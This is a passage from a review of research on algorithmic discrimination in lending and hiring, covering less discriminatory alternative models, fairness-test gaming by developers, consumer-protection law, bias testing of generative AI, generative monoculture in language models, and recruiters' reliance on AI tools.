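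Employers who worry that any effort to reduce bias is itself discrimination could also cite *The Debiasing Imperative*, the working paper on Title VII by Black, Burrows, Kim and Yang.

Cost may be less of an obstacle. Samad, Akinwumi and colleagues (2025), in *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, suggest that organisations with few resources start by comparing different types of model before fine-tuning any. The team, mostly from the National Fair Housing Alliance, also reports that an earlier project reduced racial disparities in mortgage approvals by 13% without making the system less accurate.

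### Could plaintiffs search instead?

The Upstart investigation supports the claim that outsiders are badly placed to search for alternatives. Even with the company's cooperation, the monitor needed most of two years. The case also shows that finding an alternative may not end the dispute. The monitor counted a model as equally good if its performance fell within the range of uncertainty around the original's score. Black and colleagues report that Upstart rejected this method, objecting that the alternative would reduce accuracy too much. A duty to search would not have resolved this disagreement without a rule about how much performance a company must be willing to lose.

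Plaintiffs who do get the data can find an apparent alternative too easily. Laufer and colleagues point out that anyone with the records can write a rule that memorises which past borrowers repaid and approves every recent applicant. The rule is perfectly accurate on the past borrowers and shows no gap among the recent applicants, but it is useless for deciding about the next one. They therefore define an LDA as a model that people can reasonably expect to be at least as accurate as the original, with a significantly smaller gap. A court would have to ask, for example, whether a plaintiff's model is so complicated that it has probably just fitted the old data.

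This strengthens the case for making developers search, since they can set aside test data before they start. But it weakens another suggestion in the LDA article, that a model the company considered and rejected could be evidence against it. With random forests on Adult, the model that looked fairest during the search was the fairest on new data only 30% to 37% of the time, so even honest developers will often reject a model that would have turned out fairer.

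*Operationalizing the Search for Less Discriminatory Alternatives in Fair Lending* (Gillis, Meursault and Ustun, 2024) presents a method that could help both sides. It either finds a less discriminatory model that performs as well or certifies that none exists. The method works only for linear models.

### Tests that flatter a model

A model can also look fair by luck. In *D-Hacking*, Black, Gillis and Hall compare this risk to p-hacking, in which researchers try analyses until one gives a statistically significant result. They trained four types of model on Boston mortgage data, using software meant to reduce the gap between men and women, and repeated this with ten random splits of the data into training and test sets.

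Logistic regression had by far the largest average gap, 20.1 percentage points, about twice that of the other types. On one split, however, its gap was only 6.7 points, the smallest of the four. A lender that tested its models only on that split would pick the most discriminatory type as the fairest, perhaps in good faith. Using a model in a new place can cause the same problem. When the team trained a logistic regression model on one part of Boston and tested it on another, its gap rose from 8.7 to 30.6 points.

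A duty to search could make D-hacking more common, because companies would benefit from reporting a small gap and would have many models to choose from. For this reason, the LDA article recommends that they test fairness as rigorously as accuracy. In the D-hacking paper, Black and colleagues also recommend that developers register their tests in advance, document every analysis, and give users a way to check the system on their own data. Full documentation is probably the most valuable, because it would let an investigator see how many tests the developer ran before the favourable one.

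### Consumer-protection law as a second route

Disparate impact is no longer the only legal basis that Black has studied. Gillis, Stacy and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic UDAP*, a paper Black co-wrote, consider the US ban on unfair or deceptive acts or practices. A practice is unfair if it meets three conditions:

- It causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury to consumers.
- Consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury.
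- Benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it.

Some regulators have treated the unfairness test as much the same as disparate impact. The team disagrees, and ran a lending simulation to show why. They trained 250 to 464 models on each of three datasets (Adult, German Credit and Boston mortgage data) and asked which ones a lender might have to accept as alternatives. For disparate impact, they allowed any fairer model that lost no more than a fixed amount of accuracy, up to two percentage points. For unfairness, they required the disparity between groups to shrink by one to four points for every point of accuracy lost.

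Each test accepted some models that the other rejected. On German Credit, some models almost eliminated the gap but lost about 4.5 points of accuracy, so they failed the disparate impact test but passed the unfairness test. On Adult, one model narrowed the gap by only 0.75 points. It passed the looser disparate impact thresholds because it lost less than one point of accuracy, but it failed every version of the unfairness test. The team chose how much accuracy could be traded for a smaller gap only as an illustration, so the simulation cannot predict how a court would rule.

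The law leaves several questions open. No regulator has said how large a disparity counts as substantial injury, or how much accuracy a lender must give up to reduce it. The team argues that people cannot reasonably avoid discrimination by a system they cannot inspect, but the CFPB has removed similar language from its guidance. Which benefits a court counts may matter most, because Gillis and colleagues count only accuracy, and many more disparities would be lawful if a court also counted cheaper or more widely available loans.

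The approach has had a difficult start. The Federal Trade Commission first used its unfairness power against discrimination in 2022, in a case against the car dealer Passport, and one commissioner objected that the statute was not an anti-discrimination law. The CFPB tried to add discrimination to its examination manual for unfair practices, but a federal court struck this down in 2023, and the bureau dropped its appeal in 2025. State laws may prove more useful. All fifty states have a similar statute, although seven exempt most lenders.

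### What lenders do, and where the law stands

For a short time, a federal regulator, the CFPB, came close to adopting the duty to search. According to Oxford Law Blogs (2024), it discussed LDAs for the first time in its fair lending report for 2023, and said that lenders had to develop a process for considering a range of less discriminatory models. Upstart now presents itself as a supporter of the search for LDAs, describing it in *The Power of Adversarial Debiasing* as a priority from the beginning. That is hard to reconcile with Upstart's refusal to adopt the monitor's approach.

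*The Fair Lending Model* (Black, Bogen and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence, drawn from interviews with 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and outside specialists. Every interviewee at a lender covered by fair lending law described a dedicated team, and many said they searched for an LDA when a model showed a disparate impact. But most used a basic method, removing one input at a time and retraining. Only a few built thousands of models and chose the fairest within one or two percentage points of the original's performance.

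Lenders often made the search unnecessarily hard. Many withheld demographic data and test results from the people who built a model, to avoid any suggestion that race had influenced it. One engineer said colleagues would hear that a model had to change but not what was wrong with it. Executives could also reject a fairer model as too expensive. Some modellers refused to accept even tiny losses of performance, though their companies let models deteriorate by 2.5% or 5% before retraining them.

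Lenders did this work mainly because regulators examined them regularly. They worried much less about private lawsuits. One lawyer said that without the legal risk, "we wouldn't even do this review".

That pressure has weakened. Early in President Trump's second term, the CFPB told its staff to stop investigative work. In April 2025 Trump issued an executive order denouncing disparate impact liability as a threat to meritocracy. An executive order cannot repeal a statute, but by June 2026 the CFPB had also finalised a rule removing disparate impact from Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act.

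Courts still recognize the doctrine. Congress wrote it into employment law, the Supreme Court confirmed in 2015 that it applies to housing, and lower courts have consistently found that it applies to credit. Private plaintiffs can still sue, and state attorneys general have taken up some of the consumer cases that the CFPB abandoned. But if Black and colleagues are right that examinations prompt most of the search for less discriminatory algorithms, lenders may search less even though the statutes have not changed.

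## Research at NYU on generative AI and hiring

In 2024, Black began working on the problems of testing large language models for discrimination, which now take up much of her research. A lending model approves or refuses each application, so anyone with its results can compare approval rates between groups. If an employer uses a large language model to summarise job applications, a person still decides whom to interview, and the summaries themselves have no approval rate. The same model may also tutor schoolchildren or answer medical questions, and its developer cannot test every use in advance.

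Black co-wrote *Towards Effective Discrimination Testing for Generative AI* (Zollo, Rajaneesh et al., 2024), which argues that the usual bias tests do not give regulators what they need. Disparate impact law is fairly easy to apply when a language model itself picks the applicants, but harder to apply when the model only influences the person who picks them. Federal guidance at the time told agencies to test AI in conditions close to actual use but did not explain how. The team ran four experiments to show that a developer could follow such guidance, pass a bias test and still release a discriminatory system. The paper appeared at FAccT in 2025.

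### A fair score and an unfair result

In one experiment, GPT-4o wrote 250 CVs without names for a social work job. The team made four copies of each, identical except for a name and email address typical of a white, Black, Asian or Hispanic applicant. Five small language models summarised the CVs. Another model, acting as a hiring manager, then read each summary and decided whether to offer an interview.

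The team first scored the summaries with ROUGE, a common measure of how much of a reference summary's wording reappears in a new one. Each summariser's scores differed by no more than 0.02 between groups, and Llama-2-7B had the highest average, so a developer could reasonably have chosen it and reported no bias. But when the simulated manager read its summaries, white applicants got interviews at a rate about 5% higher than Black or Hispanic applicants with the same CVs. With Gemma-2-2B, the largest gap was under 2%.

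In one pair of summaries by Qwen-2, the least fair of the five models, the summary for "John Harris" was 1,009 characters long and described his interpersonal skills as excellent, while the one for "Diego Hernandez" was 733 characters long and described the same skills as strong. Hernandez's summary had the better ROUGE score, 0.42 against 0.33, but the manager interviewed Harris and turned Hernandez down.

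To check whether the manager was reacting to the names or to the summaries, the team had Llama-2-7B summarise the CVs without names and added the names afterwards. The manager was then much less biased, so most of the bias probably came from the summaries.

Zollo and colleagues recommend measures that suit the task. They compared the summaries' tone, length, and frequency of words suggesting reliability or emotional intelligence. Gemma-2-2B treated the groups more equally on all of these, so a developer who used them might have chosen it. The evidence for this remedy is thin, though. With only five models, some measures could match the interview gap by chance, and the manager was a program in a simulation that the team did not intend to be realistic. A developer who can pick the measures can also pick flattering ones, which would be another form of D-hacking.

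Later work has reached similar conclusions. *Bias in the Tails* (2026) also examines AI-written CV summaries, and reports that an applicant's name affects how favourably they describe the person. *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System* (2026) tested 18 models that rate call-centre staff. The models' verdicts flipped in about 5% to 13% of cases when details that should not matter changed. GPT-4o-mini and a version of GPT-5-mini were within two percentage points in accuracy, but their flip rates were 10.9% and 6.3%. An employer choosing between them could therefore get a fairer system with similar accuracy, much as the work on model multiplicity would predict.

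### Tests that depend on the tester

The other three experiments concern offensive or degrading output, which traditional discrimination law mostly does not cover. One examined red teaming, in which testers try to provoke a system into harmful behaviour. Developers often have a language model write the attacks. The team had seven models write 1,000 questions each, put the word "women" into them, and counted how often four chatbots gave toxic answers. Across all the attackers, Llama-3-8B was clearly the most toxic chatbot. But a developer who used only attacks from Mistral-7B would have concluded that Llama-3-8B was the least toxic.

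Results also changed when the attack came in the middle of a conversation. The team put up to five exchanges about school maths or health before each hostile question, this time about gay people. Gemma-2-2B looked worse than the larger Gemma-2-9B when the question came alone, but consistently better when it came after other exchanges.

Users can also change a system's behaviour by adjusting its settings, such as the guidance scale in the image generator Stable Diffusion 3. With the scale set to 3, a program that detects sexual content gave similar scores to pictures of white, Black, Asian and Latina women. At 7 and above, it scored the pictures of Latina women far higher than the others. A developer who tested only the lowest setting would have missed this difference.

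The team suggests using several attackers, publishing the code and prompts, simulating longer conversations, and warning users about risky settings. It also argues that better testing methods must come before policy. That could delay policy for a long time, and the interviews with lenders suggest that pressure from regulators can push companies to develop methods.

### The same answer for everyone

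A language model can treat every group alike and still cause harm by giving everyone much the same answer. Wu, Black and Chandrasekaran (2024), in *Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models*, studied this by comparing models' output with human writing. They chose an attribute of the text, such as whether a book review is positive, and said that a model shows generative monoculture when:

spread of the attribute in the model's output < spread of the attribute in its training data

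They measured spread differently depending on the attribute. For topics they used entropy, which is zero when every review has the same topic and highest when the reviews are evenly divided among topics. For the algorithms in two computer programs they used the Jaccard index, which is the number of algorithms the programs share divided by the number of different algorithms found in either. If one program uses sorting and search, and the other uses sorting and recursion, the index is 1/3. A high average index means the programs vary little in the algorithms they use.

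Companies rarely publish their training data, so the team had to guess which public datasets the models had learned from. For book reviews, it chose the website Goodreads. For each of 742 books, the team took ten human reviews, asked each model to write ten more, and used a classifier to mark every review as positive or negative. The table shows the share of books for which all the reviews were positive.

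| Source of the reviews | Training after the initial stage | Books with only positive reviews |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Goodreads users | – | 2.8% |
| Llama-2-13b | None | 5.9% |
| Vicuna-13b | Example conversations | 44.7% |
| Llama-2-13b-chat | Includes human feedback | 82.1% |
| GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | Includes human feedback | 100% |

Vicuna and Llama-2-chat both started as Llama-2, so most of their narrowing must have come from later training. Wu and colleagues mainly blame reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards a model for answers that people prefer. But the two models' training data also differed, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of the training method.

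The experiment also compares ten people with one model asked ten times, and one person asked ten times would probably repeat themselves too. Monoculture becomes a problem when millions of readers consult the same few models and stop hearing arguments against a book.

Less varied output can also be useful. The team gave GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet 100 easy programming problems and compared their correct solutions with human ones. A plagiarism detector found no similarity among the human solutions to any problem, but a great deal among the models' solutions. The models were also more than twice as accurate as the average human, and their programs ran faster and used less memory. Most people who ask for code would gladly accept less variety in return for these improvements, but many companies could end up with the same security flaws.

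Simple fixes did not restore the variety. Asking for a review in the style of a particular person lowered the share of books for which Llama-2-chat wrote only positive reviews to 58.1%, but GPT-4 still wrote only positive reviews for 97.6% of books. Raising the temperature setting, which makes unlikely words more common, soon produced nonsense. At the most random settings, only about half of Llama-2-chat's reviews were usable. Wu and colleagues concluded that developers need training methods that preserve diversity.

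Later studies find similar repetition in other models, some of them newer. *CreativityNeuro* (2026) used a word-association test on six Llama, Phi and Qwen models. On average, a quarter of each model's answers came from its ten most common words, and "galaxy", "quasar" and "xylophone" were among the most common in all three families. *Language Models are Lazy Poets* (2026), which includes some models from 2025, reports the same kind of narrowing in poetry. These results support the general pattern, but not the exact figures for book reviews.

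The cause of the sameness is less certain. *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (2026) traces it to models that have had no later training, so human feedback would be only part of the explanation. The paper also cites a finding that models trained on human preferences can do better than untuned ones when quality counts as well as variety. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports success with further training, the kind of remedy Wu and colleagues wanted.

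### Asking in several languages

Most users cannot retrain a model, but they can change what they ask it. Wang, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Multilingual Prompting for Improving LLM Generation Diversity*, a team that included Black, proposed asking the same question in several languages:

1. Translate the question, and add a cultural cue to each version, such as telling the model that it is a Chinese-speaking assistant.
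2. Collect the answers and translate them back into English.
3. Combine them by listing them all, summarising them or picking one at random.

The team used English, Chinese and Japanese in its main tests, and listed all the answers. In one task, models chose among reasons for agreeing or disagreeing with divisive statements, such as "It's wrong to keep your health a secret". The table shows the entropy of the chosen reasons on a scale from 0 (no variety) to 1 (maximum variety). The rival methods were raising the temperature and using invented personas.

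| Model | English only | Best rival method | Multilingual prompting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 0.079 | 0.166 | 0.300 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.089 | 0.128 | 0.304 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.050 | 0.135 | 0.304 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.094 | 0.236 | 0.555 |

These are large relative gains, but the models still varied less than people do. GPT-4o reached 0.247 on the simpler question of whether it agreed with a statement. Between 25% and 75% of human annotators had agreed with each statement, so three annotators picked at random would average more than 0.5.

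In the other task, models named people in various professions, such as inspiring writers. Variety in nationality, ethnicity and region rose from about 0.32 to 0.42, while no rival method exceeded 0.38.

Translating the question also made the answers more reliable. When the team asked in Chinese, 92 of 105 Chinese names belonged to real people in the right profession, compared with 77 when the team asked in English and only told the model that it spoke Chinese. On school maths problems, multilingual prompting lowered accuracy by around 5% for GPT-4o and the larger Llama model, and hardly at all for GPT-4o-mini. The method makes most sense for questions with many good answers, but the team does not settle how to identify them.

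### Recruiters who feel in control

Surati and colleagues interviewed 22 recruiters about how they work with generative AI, whereas the CV experiment had used a program in place of the hiring manager. They messaged 560 people in the US on LinkedIn, of whom 41 were interested and 19 gave an interview. The other three were an acquaintance and two referrals. The interviews lasted about an hour each and took place between September and December 2025. The paper appeared at FAccT in Montreal in June 2026.

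Almost all the recruiters said they made the hiring decisions and AI did only minor tasks, but their descriptions of the work suggest that AI did more. One director said his team did not use AI for "real decisions", but they used Google's Gemini to turn their conversations with hiring managers into interview questions and scoring rubrics. His staff once used a rubric without noticing that its seventh item had nothing to do with the questions they had asked. Another recruiter put AI summaries of interviews into candidates' files and said people very rarely checked the transcripts.

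The team calls generative AI an "invisible architect" because it shapes what recruiters look for and see before they make a decision. A third recruiter let an AI agent screen applicants and could advance the ones it approved "almost blindly". She still felt in control because she was responsible and the bot followed her instructions. Her responsibility may establish who is accountable, but it does not mean that anyone has examined the decision.

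Many recruiters had little choice about using AI. One company made using it a goal for every department, and several people feared falling behind competitors. Applicants were using AI too, which brought in more applications, many of them unsuitable or suspiciously polished. Some recruiters now distrusted a CV that matched the job too well. They relied more on "gut instinct" and on whether a candidate would fit the company's culture, which could bring back the bias they hoped AI would remove.

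Other accounts described AI reducing bias. One chief executive had not wanted to hire an applicant whom a colleague already knew. ChatGPT shortlisted the applicant, she did well in the assessments, and the executive hired her. The case shows how a tool can make someone reconsider, though a single case cannot show that ChatGPT is unbiased.

The effect on skills was also mixed. A junior recruiter worried about being unable to do her job without ChatGPT, and another said she was "just reading from a prompter" when she asked technical questions written by AI. But one recruiter had used ChatGPT to learn Excel formulas and could now write some herself.

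The paper's summary goes too far in saying that participants reported only marginal efficiency gains, since one said that AI saved 60% of the day and another that it helped "massively". The evidence that AI failed to improve hiring is also narrow, because the quotations about flat placement numbers and higher staff turnover all come from the same recruiter.

### Do biased recommendations change decisions?

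The interviews are not enough to answer this question, since they record what a small group of AI users remembered and chose to say. Three of them withheld details because of company policy. Nobody measured whom these users hired or compared them with recruiters who did not use AI.

*No Thoughts Just AI*, a 2025 paper by Wilson, Sim and colleagues, describes an experiment in which 528 people chose among white, Black, Hispanic and Asian candidates for 16 occupations. Without AI, or with recommendations that showed no racial preference, participants chose candidates from each group equally often. When the AI favoured one group, participants favoured it too, up to 90% of the time. Even people who had a low opinion of the recommendations sometimes followed them.

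The participants were not professional recruiters, who might be better at resisting the AI's influence. The AI also made explicit recommendations, while many of the tools described in the interviews work less visibly, through rubrics and summaries. The experiment gives reason to doubt the recruiters' confidence, but it does not show how much a biased rubric would sway them.

Data on real outcomes exist for an older kind of hiring tool. In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) analysed four million applications screened by pymetrics, which scored applicants on how they played online games. Overall, its models recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white ones, a gap small enough to pass the usual US test. When the researchers examined each position separately, as US guidelines require, 10.6% of the positions they could test failed it for Black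 applicants. A similar study of generative tools would need records of the rubrics and summaries as well as the decisions.

Surati and colleagues see a gap in the law here. European data protection rules, for example, give people rights over decisions "based solely on automated processing". An employer whose staff make the final choice may fall outside these rules, even if AI wrote the job description, the questions and the scoring rubric. The team suggests requiring recruiters to explain their own reasoning before they see the AI's output. This would make them think independently about a candidate, but it would not reveal bias in the rubric. The measures that Zollo and colleagues propose compare summaries of identical CVs under different names, but a rubric usually contains no applicant's name to change.
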